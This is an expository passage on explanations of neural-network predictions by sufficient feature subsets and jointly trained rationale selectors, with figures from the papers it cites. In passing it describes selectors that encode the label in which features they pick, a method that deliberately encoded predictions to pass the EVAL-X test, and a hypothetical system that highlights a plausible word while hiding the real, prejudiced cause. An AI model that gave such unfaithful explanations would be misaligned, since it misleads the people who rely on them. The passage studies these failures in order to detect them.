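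These results are useful to an auditor who wants to know which boxes on the form generally determine the lender's decisions. For an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, the same paper gives only negative results. With a neural network or a tree ensemble, finding a minimal probabilistic subset for a single prediction remains NP-hard even when $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within even a thousand times the smallest size, even if the dataset contains a single row.

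Hardness results describe the worst case, and the running times above show that some explanations for small networks can be found in seconds. But the hardness results do mean that no method can be expected to quickly find short, proven explanations of single predictions for every large network.

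## Models trained to select their own evidence

All the searches described so far start over for every prediction. The alternative is to train a network to pick out the evidence as it makes the prediction, so that an explanation takes a single run. The best-known design pairs a selector with a predictor.

### How the selector and the predictor learn

The selector gives each word of a review a probability of being selected. A random draw from these probabilities produces a list $z$, with $z_t = 1$ if word $t$ is selected and 0 otherwise. The predictor then uses the selected words to estimate the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Lei and colleagues built one selector that decides on each word separately and a recurrent one that also uses its earlier decisions, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

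Nobody tells the networks which words are the right ones. They learn from reviews and ratings alone, by minimising

$$\text{cost} = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $y$ is the reviewer's rating and $\hat{y}$ is the predictor's estimate. Instead of fixed limits on length and broken phrases, the cost includes charges of $\lambda_1$ per selected word and $\lambda_2$ per switch. In the beer experiments, $\lambda_1$ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ was twice as large. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, the six-word phrase about the beer's colour costs $6 \times 0.0003 + 2 \times 0.0006 = 0.003$, while six scattered words cost 0.009. These charges are large enough to matter, since the mean squared error of a network that read the full reviews was 0.0087.

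A review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible selections, far too many to average over. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections for each review and adjust the selector's parameters $\theta$ using the identity

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost} \times \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

For example, suppose the selector picks "gorgeous" with probability 0.5, and a parameter $\theta$ controls that probability through an S-shaped logistic curve. The derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is then 0.5 when the draw includes the word and −0.5 when it doesn't. If the loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it, multiplying each loss by its derivative gives 0.005 and −0.025, which average to −0.01. Because this average is negative, raising $\theta$ lowers the expected loss, so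 training makes the selector pick "gorgeous" more often.

### What the beer results measured

Beers that look good also tend to get high marks for smell and taste, so a sentence about smell could help predict the rating for appearance. To weaken this connection, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because the other ratings predicted that aspect badly.

They tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence covers. The table gives the precision, which is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect, and, in brackets, the percentage of the review selected.

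| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Attention weights | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Selector, separate decisions | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
| Selector, recurrent | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |

This is impressive for a system that learned without any marked sentences. But precision counts "the" as much as "red-amber" if both come from the sentence about appearance, so it measures whether the selector found the right topic. It doesn't show that the predictor relied on what the words mean. For example, a selector would score 100% if it picked the first word of that sentence for good-looking beers and the last word for ugly ones.

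A second experiment tested whether the selected words could replace the full text when searching for similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when relevant questions rank near the top. Selecting about 12% of the words scored 54.6, slightly better than the full body of the question (53.0) but worse than the title its author had written (60.0).

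### How a selection becomes a code

Because the selector reads the whole text, its choice can encode the prediction, as in the Trojan explanations described earlier. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls the extreme case degeneration and illustrates it with a selector that keeps only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. Applied to some invented beer reviews, it would work like this:

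| Review | Label | Selected word |
|---|---|---|
| This pours a gorgeous amber | positive | This |
| My friends all loved it | positive | My |
| It looks like swamp water | negative | water |
| I would never drink this | negative | this |

Blanks replace the missing words, so the predictor can tell whether a word came first or last, and it needs only that position to predict the label. The word "this" therefore supports a positive prediction in one review and a negative one in another. The one-word rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does, but it gives no reason for the prediction.

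Training doesn't discourage the code. Under the penalties above, the penalty for selecting a single word is at most 0.0015, half that for the phrase about the beer's colour. The prediction can also be just as accurate, because the selector has access to the whole review.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a code can develop by accident. Early in training, the selector picks words more or less at random, and it may happen to pick a hyphen in several negative reviews. The predictor learns that a hyphen means negative, which rewards the selector for picking more hyphens. In one of the paper's examples, a system of this design correctly predicted a negative rating for aroma from "-" alone, although the review contained the words "stale cereal grains dominate". In the paper's experiments, the selections usually improved when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector,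 and were best when its learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

Images give a selector even more positions to use as a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* tested L2X, another jointly trained system, on handwritten digits. L2X could select only one of the 784 pixels in each image, yet it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel gives very little information about which digit was written, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, using a different position for each of the ten digits.

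### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a general definition. Let $s(x)$ be the set of features that the selector picks for input $x$. The selector encodes if, for some explanations that occur with a probability above zero,

$$p\bigl(y \mid x_S = a,\ s(x) = S\bigr) \neq p\bigl(y \mid x_S = a\bigr).$$

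The right side is the probability of label $y$ given only that the features in $S$ have the values $a$. The left side also conditions on the selector having picked those features. If half of all reviews that begin with "This" are positive, the word alone gives a probability of 0.5. But if the selector picks the first word only in positive reviews, knowing that it picked "This" raises the probability to 1.

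Encoding can be much harder to spot than this. Puli and colleagues imagine reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then select "terrible" because it is a stronger sign of a negative review. The rationale looks convincing even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day, not the movie.

Another kind of encoding leaves out the feature that determines which other features matter. *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of a patient with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show whichever image matters and omit the troponin result.

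Puli and colleagues analyse a small mathematical model of this situation. In medical terms, the troponin, heart scan and X-ray results are each equally likely to be good or bad, independently of one another. The outcome matches the heart scan 90% of the time if the troponin result is bad, and matches the X-ray 90% of the time if it is good. A bad heart scan alone gives a 0.7 probability of a bad outcome, because the scan is irrelevant half the time. But if the selector picked the scan, the troponin result must be bad, and the probability rises to 0.9. The scan is real evidence, but the reader can't see why it matters for this patient.

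The definition of encoding is strict. Suppose a selector highlights "good" only when the word describes the film and not the popcorn. Knowing that the selector chose "good" then makes a positive review more likely than the word alone would, so the selection counts as encoding, although most people would accept "good" as a rationale. Puli and colleagues would want the selection to include the words that show what "good" refers to, which would make the rationale more self-contained but also longer.

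### Testing for encoding

Jacovi and Goldberg's test predicts the decision from the pattern of selected positions, so it can find a code based on position. It would miss the "terrible" code, which depends on which words the selector picks.

ROAR tests a selector by masking the features it selected and retraining a model on the remaining input. If the retrained model still predicts well, the selector missed some evidence. This catches the code based on first and last words, since nearly the whole review remains. It fails on the patient with chest pain because, once the relevant image is masked, the other image and the troponin result don't help predict the outcome. The explanation therefore gets the best possible score despite the encoding.

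*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. These random selections are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features were kept and must rely on their values. The test then gives the evaluator the features that the selector chose. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

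| System | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X, INVASE and BASE-X train the selector and predictor together, which lets the selector encode the prediction in its choice of features. Guessing would be about 10% accurate, so nearly all of L2X's accuracy came from this code. To prevent this, "Have We Learned to Explain?" proposes REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections of features.

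Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. Short explanations often can't reach that score, though, and below it EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true outcome. Suppose an explanation of the chest-pain prediction may contain only one result. An encoding explanation that shows whichever image matters scores $0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 = -0.44$. Always showing troponin, which involves no encoding, scores lower, at $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

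*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that the test can also miss deliberate encoding. One method encoded its predictions in its choice of words, based on how strongly each word is associated with each label. With only ten words selected from each film review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff below which the test flags encoding.

Puli and colleagues measure encoding directly, as the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the selected values are known:

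$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S = a)\,\bigr],$$

where $E_S$ is 1 if the selector picks exactly the set $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is mutual information. This is 0 exactly when there is no encoding. For the patient with chest pain it is about 0.15 bits. Their test STRIPE-X builds on this measure, and they prove that it ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a large language model produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

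Under this ranking, a selector that always picks the same irrelevant feature must rank above one whose rationales are useful but encode slightly, because the first selector doesn't encode. The amount of encoding is therefore worth reporting separately from how well the selected values predict the label.

### Changing how the networks train

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. The selector's cost then includes

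$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0),$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's error, $L_c$ is the third network's error and $h$ is a margin. The charge disappears only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least $h$. One of the paper's examples is a beer that looks like swamp water. A version without the third network selected ". looks", "no" and "no", while the full system selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

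This penalises the code based on first and last words. It can also make rationales longer, because a review that praises a beer's colour in three places may need all three included. It can't prevent the encoding in the chest-pain example, where the unselected results are already useless.

*FR* ("folded rationalization") uses a simpler remedy, in which the selector and the predictor share the layers that turn words into internal representations, and each has only one small layer of its own. Since the shared layers also process the full text, they should be less likely to specialise in a code. Liu and colleagues prove that, if training reaches its optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up only of uninformative words, so a code of hyphens can't work. The proof doesn't cover codes made of informative words, such as "terrible".

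To test the remedy, the researchers first taught the selector to signal whether a review was positive by picking the first word of positive reviews and not of negative ones. Once this signal was about 75% accurate, they began joint training to predict the rating for palate. They compared the system's selections with the words people had marked, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the system selected. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

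With separate networks, the predictions were 87.6% accurate, but the F1 score was only 8.8. Sharing layers raised F1 to 51.0 and lowered accuracy to 84.8%, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have favoured the system with the worse explanations. The code still lowered F1 when layers were shared, since the same system reached 67.0 without it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, found that predictors in Lei and colleagues' design sometimes failed on the full text, although a predictor that interprets the evidence correctly should work there too. On hotel reviews, one that did well on rationales about service recognised only 1% of the positive reviews when given the full text. For cleanliness, the figure was 0%.

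One remedy is to train another predictor on full texts first and then freeze it. The selector must pick words from which both predictors get the right label. The frozen predictor took no part in developing a code between the selector and the original predictor, so it should not treat a hyphen as a signal for a label. When the networks were versions of BERT, the original design reached 92.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 20.5 on beer appearance, while the new one reached 89.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 72.8.

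The frozen predictor learned from complete reviews, so its response to a few isolated words may be unreliable for the reasons Hase and colleagues gave. It would presumably also predict a negative review from the word "terrible", whatever the word described.

The 2023 paper reports higher F1 scores than all the methods it compares on the standard tests, but shared layers aren't among them, although the two papers have the same lead author. Putting their results side by side gives a different picture:

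| Task | Original design | Shared layers | Frozen predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

Each remedy scores best on three tasks, mostly by small margins. The scores measure agreement with people, so they are evidence that the rationales are plausible but only indirect evidence about encoding.

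REAL-X addresses the cause more directly by training its predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn patterns in the selector's output. In three artificial datasets where one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X did so between 24% and 62% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked four systems' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next best system had 2.29.

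However, REAL-X rewards the selector for much the same thing that EVAL-X measures. If the length penalty is high enough to force very short selections, the selector could favour the relevant image over the troponin result for the same reason that EVAL-X does.

### An opponent who selects misleading evidence

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) adds a second selector that works against the first. The predictor, Arthur, receives features from either Merlin, which is trained to make Arthur predict the correct class, or Morgana, which is trained to make Arthur predict the wrong one. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's features don't lead it to the correct class or Morgana's features lead it to the wrong one.

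Simple codes don't work when there is an opponent. If Arthur took being shown a review's first word as a sign that the review was positive, Morgana could show him the first word of a negative one. A code of commas and full stops would also fail, because most reviews contain both. Arthur can only trust features that are hard to find in the other class. Even an ordinary word like "good" may not be convincing if many negative reviews contain it.

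The paper proves that if Arthur rarely fails, the selected features completely determine the class on a set containing almost all of the data. This guarantee is about the features' values, and a code provides no such guarantee. But it applies only to that set, and the paper gives an example of how much the remaining inputs can matter.

Suppose there are two classes of images. In class A, six images each show a different fruit, and a seventh shows six different fish. In class B, six images each show one of those fish, and a seventh shows all six fruits. Every fruit appears once in each class, so a banana is not evidence for either class. But Merlin can show a fruit for class A and a fish for class B, and Arthur can accept these as proof. This works for 12 of the 14 images. Merlin has no fruit to show for the class A image full of fish, and Morgana can fool Arthur by showing a fruit from the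 class B image full of fruit. Without those two images, each feature determines the class, as the theorem guarantees, but on the full data each feature is uninformative.

In practice the guarantee also depends on Morgana being a capable opponent. If the Morgana network is poorly trained, Arthur's failure rate may be low only because Morgana did not find the misleading features.

Even so, this is the most convincing of these remedies in principle, because it tests the predictor against selections chosen to expose a code, while the others mostly make codes harder to learn.

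### Sufficient subset training

A recent approach keeps the prediction on the full input and trains the same network to explain it. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call this sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs: the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network runs once on the full input and once with the features outside the subset masked, and it minimises

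$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error on the full input. $L_{\text{faith}}$ is large if the network doesn't predict the same class from the masked input as from the full input. $L_{\text{card}}$ adds up the numbers for all the features, which keeps the subset small. Masking can replace the unselected features with a fixed baseline or random values, or use an attack that searches for the most harmful small changes to them. The table shows results for each kind of masking. "Sufficient" is the percentage of test inputs that kept their prediction under the kind of masking used in training.

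| Data | Masking | Features selected | Sufficient | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| MNIST digits | random | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| MNIST digits | baseline | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| ImageNet photos | attack | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | baseline | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | random | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |

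Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, but each explanation then takes a millisecond or less. On film reviews, the search by Carter and colleagues took about 15 seconds per explanation, but under baseline masking it found somewhat smaller subsets (22.6% of the words) that were sufficient at nearly the same rate (97.9%). With random masking, the trained network's explanations were long, at half the review.

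Sufficient subset training doesn't rule out encoding. The part of the network that picks the features has access to the whole input, and $L_{\text{faith}}$ rewards any selection that leads to the same class, whether through the features' values or through a code. The network must also classify complete inputs correctly, but masked inputs usually look so different from complete ones that it could learn a code that it uses only on masked inputs.

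This is a real concern because, with random masking, about five pixels out of 784 were enough to preserve the prediction while all the others were noise. Those pixels might lie at the places that best distinguish one digit from another, or their positions might encode the digit. Bassan and colleagues measure size, sufficiency, speed and accuracy, and a selection that encodes the digit could do well on all four. An evaluator trained on random selections, as in EVAL-X, could show how much information those five pixels carry by themselves.

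## When the sufficient part makes no sense to a person

Five pixels may be enough for a network to recognise a handwritten digit, but a person shown only those pixels could not tell which digit it was. Most searches for small subsets assume that smaller subsets are easier to interpret, which *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls a "widely held belief". Experiments with people show that this belief can be badly wrong.

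### Questions cut down to a word or two

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called input reduction. It deletes words from a text one at a time for as long as the model's answer stays the same, each time choosing a word that seems to matter little to the model's confidence. This resembles the backward selection described earlier, except that it estimates each word's importance from the gradient.

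"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" removes words from a model's input for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It tests this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Only the question or the second sentence is shortened. On average, 2.3 words of the questions and 1.5 words of the second sentences were enough to keep the answer. In one example, a paragraph explains that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

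For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also asked workers to choose between the reduced version and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
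|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| Sentence is neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The model is 100% accurate on both the original and reduced versions of these examples, because the reduction never changes its answer. People mostly did far worse with the reduced versions, and on most tasks they barely preferred them to random words.

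Sometimes the reduced text suggests a different answer to a person. Given "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the model correctly predicted that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts it. The model still predicted a contradiction when the second sentence was reduced to "dancing", although that word fits the first sentence.

However, "did" isn't sufficient by itself, because the model still had the whole paragraph. It is more accurate to say that, given this paragraph, the model needs almost nothing from the question. Described this way, the result is much less mysterious, and it is something a developer would want to know.

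### Fifty pixels of a photo

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied sufficient input subsets to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes. For photos that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, about 25 of the 1,024 pixels were enough to keep that confidence. These pixels were scattered and showed no recognisable part of the object. The researchers call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

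To test whether people could recognise the objects, four volunteers classified 100 photos that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. The volunteers first saw the 5% of pixels that had survived longest in the backward selection, then 30%, then 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% respectively. Guessing would give 10%, and people recognise about 94% of the complete photos. One of the networks, a ResNet18, classified 95.2% of all the test photos correctly from the full image and 94.8% from the selected 5%.

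Four people are very few, but the gap is so large that a bigger sample would be unlikely to close it.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, a network needed 9% of the pixels on average to stay at least 90% confident. A person could sometimes guess what the network had picked up in these photos. The subset for a pizza was mostly the shape of the plate and the table around it, the subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of pixels in the sky.

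### Sentences people marked as evidence

People's own choice of evidence can also fail to convince the model. In their original paper on sufficient input subsets, Carter and colleagues used beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma. They took reviews with a high rating that the model had also predicted to be high, masked everything outside the marked sentences, and measured the change in the score:

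$$\text{QHS} = f(x_S) - f(x),$$

where $S$ contains the marked words and QHS stands for the quality of the human selection. A value near 0 means that the marked sentences are enough for the model, and a large negative value means that they aren't.

In one review the score barely changed, from 0.900 to 0.903, but in another it fell from 0.928 to 0.624, below the 0.85 threshold for a strongly positive prediction. The paper reports that the marked sentences often didn't contain enough information to preserve the decision. When they did, the model's sufficient subset was also more likely to lie inside them, with a correlation of 0.49.

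These sentences would be very plausible explanations, since people chose them. They would be unfaithful for the second review, though, because the model needed something else to reach its score. Carter and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in its training data.

Masking could account for some of the fall. The researchers tested their mask, an average word vector, by substituting it for 10,000 words one at a time, and the predictions changed very little. But replacing one word alters a review much less than replacing most of its words.

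### A bad explanation or a strange model?

A sufficient subset that makes no sense to a person may be a bad explanation, because the model used sensible evidence in the full input and the search found an odd fragment that happens to trigger the same answer. Or it may accurately show that the model relies on cues people would reject.

Feng and colleagues lean towards the first reading. They compare their reduced texts to "rubbish examples", inputs that a person would not assign to any class but that a network classifies confidently. Nobody trained these models to be unsure about nonsense, so their confidence in a one-word question is weak evidence of why they answered the full question as they did. Carter, Jain and colleagues defend the second reading. They argue that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful method should show them, and a method that prefers sensible-looking evidence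 would mislead its users.

Held-out data provide one test. If the fragments are accidents of one trained network, a new network shouldn't be able to learn anything general from them. Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the selected pixels alone and tested them on the selected pixels of new photos. For comparison, they did the same with random pixels. These are the figures for ResNet18:

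| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full photos | full photos | 95.2% |
| full photos | selected 5% | 94.8% |
| full photos | random 5% | 10.1% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 95.0% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 51.3% |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which networks of other designs can learn too.

That claim seems too strong, because the selection of pixels may encode the answer. The researchers chose the pixels in each test photo to preserve the first network's prediction, which is usually correct. A smaller network, ResNet20, reached 92.5% accuracy on full photos but 94.9% on 5% of the pixels when ResNet18 had selected them. The selection probably added information, since a twentieth of a photo should not be more informative than the whole photo.

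Random pixels can't leak the label like this, and they still gave 51.3% accuracy, about five times the accuracy of guessing. On ImageNet, a network trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5%, compared to 71.4% with selected pixels and 77.2% for a network trained and tested on full photos. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better than selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%). Scattered pixels therefore carry a lot of ordinary information that people are bad at using, and a subset can be meaningless to a person without being an artefact.

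Masking may also have produced the pattern. The network trained on full photos did no better than chance on random pixels, so the blank background alone doesn't produce the correct answer. But a search that compares many subsets can still find the few that the network responds to too strongly, as Hase and colleagues found with text.

To reduce such overreactions, Feng and colleagues continued training their models to be unsure about the reduced texts. The training maximised

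$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct answer, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced text and $H$ is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The models were about as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. When the researchers reduced the questions again, those about paragraphs kept 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, and the question about Tesla became "spend Astor money on ?". People's accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6 for paragraphs and from 40.6 to 51.9 for pictures. Training on randomly shortened texts didn't help.

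This suggests the sufficient parts were so extremely short partly because of how the original model processed fragments. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra training may also have changed which words the model uses in a complete question.

The subsets can also be tried on a different model. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences to a network of another design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This fits other researchers' earlier finding that the second sentences in that dataset contain cues that let a model do well without the first. By contrast, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's pixel subsets correctly. Carter, Jain and colleagues take this to mean that there are many patterns to learn and each network learns different ones, but the result would look much the same if each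 network had its own overreactions.

None of these tests shows directly that the model used the odd cue when it had the full input. Showing that requires changing the full input. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. The model still answered "Stanford University" with almost the same confidence, although a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about.

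This is good evidence for the second reading, because only the team's name was missing from the question. The model had barely used that name. The later steps, which ended in "did practice Super ?", are not good evidence for it, because more of the question was missing.

There is no such clear case for the pixel subsets, but some indirect evidence suggests that they matter in practice. Photos that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than photos they got right, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified ones. Lower confidence should normally mean that more pixels are needed to reach the threshold. Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore suspect that reliance on very sparse patterns causes some of the errors.

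### Requiring connected phrases or regions

An obvious response is to forbid scattered selections. Lei and colleagues penalize breaks in the selection during training, which changes the words the predictor receives. Forbidding scattered selections when explaining an existing model changes only the explanation, and may add words or pixels that were unnecessary for the prediction.

Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", and the review reads "This was not, whatever the critics say, bad." Those two words are sufficient, but the shortest unbroken phrase containing both has six words, and a reader might think that the critics matter. If only single words could be selected, none would be sufficient. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows in general that whether sufficient explanations exist depends on both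 the classifier and the rule for which parts may be selected.

Allowing only connected subsets can also make models look more alike than they are. Carter and colleagues compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, with accuracies of 99.1% and 98.3%. For the digit 4, the first network's sufficient subsets of pixels were mostly connected strokes, while the second's were spread over the whole digit. The researchers infer that the first network would more easily mistake another character for a 4 if the two shared a stroke.

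### Concepts instead of pixels

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) replaces pixels with named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the others are erased. For one picture of a ship, the set contains only "harbour", and for one picture of a deer, only "forest". A reader can immediately see that the classifier is relying on the surroundings.

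The method works on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before it assigns a class. Each concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space. To find the direction for "harbour", the researchers put several captions about harbours through CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, and average the results. They then translate between CLIP's space and the classifier's. To erase a concept, they adjust the embedding until it has no component in that direction.

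Checking a set could take a lot of computation, because the prediction has to stay the same for every combination of the other concepts. With 20 concepts, a set of one leaves 19 others, which can be combined in 524,288 ways. The researchers assume that restoring a concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, they only need to erase all 19 and run the last part of the network once. They report evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their models.

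The explanations are readable because someone chose a list of readable concepts beforehand. If the network relies on a scattered pattern of pixels that has no name, the pattern can't appear in the explanation. The pattern can still affect the result, because erasing every listed concept except "harbour" leaves behind anything in the embedding that the list doesn't cover. "Harbour" may therefore be sufficient only together with something unnamed. Canizales and colleagues also note that erasing one concept can change the strength of others in practice.

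### A series of shrinking subsets

Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, think that the smallest sufficient subset is often too sparse for people to judge the model by. A classifier has to assign even a blank image to some class, so a strange minimal subset doesn't prove that the model is bad on realistic images. They would rather show a series of subsets that starts with the full input and gradually shrinks:

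$$x = \delta_0 \geq \delta_1 \geq \dots \geq \delta_N, \qquad \lVert \delta_i - \delta_{i-1} \rVert^2 \leq \epsilon, \qquad d(\delta_i) = d(x).$$

Each $\delta_i$ is a version of the input in which some features have moved towards 0, their masked value. The inequalities on the left hold for every feature, so a feature that reaches 0 stays there. The middle condition keeps each step small, and the last one keeps the decision the same throughout. In practice the program penalises large steps instead of forbidding them.

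Running an ordinary search several times with increasing pressure for short explanations doesn't produce such a series. Each run can select different features, and more pressure sometimes produces a larger subset.

One of Luss and Dhurandhar's examples is a message about a soldier, a bullet and a pregnant young woman. It came from a medical newsgroup, but the model assigned it to one on Christianity. Input reduction leaves the words "effect", "later", "needless", "say", "woman" and "young". The last three subsets in the series have 17, 10 and 9 words, and all of them include "pregnant", "woman", "young" and shortened forms of "medical" and "anaesthetic". Luss and Dhurandhar suggest that the model treated the message as one about abortion, which Christian newsgroups probably discuss often.

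The readers supplied this plausible story. It leaves out "later", "needless" and "class", which are also in the subsets, and nothing in the example shows that "pregnant" had more influence than "needless".

In a second message, which the model wrongly assigned to a newsgroup about cars, input reduction removes every word. The series ends with seven words, including "bought", "slip" and "sound". The empty result may be the more informative of the two, because it means that the model predicts "cars" even without any text. Someone who saw only the seven words could easily invent a connection to cars.

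A user study supports the idea that a series gives people useful information. Participants saw explanations for a handwritten digit and had to identify which model had made the prediction, and many succeeded.

A larger subset can also be easier to understand without better explaining the prediction. In the CIFAR-10 test, people's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 68.2% as the share of visible pixels grew from 5% to 50%, presumably because they began to see the object. The network could already classify nearly all such photos from 5% of the pixels. The extra pixels help the reader recognise a horse, for example, but don't explain how the network recognised it from that 5%.

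### What readers assume about a highlight

People tend to attribute intentions even to inanimate things. Jacovi and Goldberg recall a 1944 experiment in which participants attributed emotions and goals to moving geometric shapes. They argue that readers do something similar with highlighted text, assuming that the system chose those words for a reason that would make sense to a person.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, readers may take a highlight as either a summary or evidence. Those who take it as a summary assume the system first picked out the important parts and then decided from those alone, while those who take it as evidence assume the system decided first and then looked for words to support the decision. The reading they choose affects what they can dispute. Suppose a long, mixed review of a book holder gets a positive prediction, and the only highlighted word is "nice". A reader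 who takes this as a summary would conclude that the product's price and sturdiness played no part, but the single word gives no grounds for that.

The demand for short, consecutive phrases can be read as an attempt to make highlights match what people expect of an explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that this can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

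Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it was right. In one invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The system predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran" but highlights "disappointed" as its explanation. Readers would find the highlight reasonable and never learn about the prejudice.

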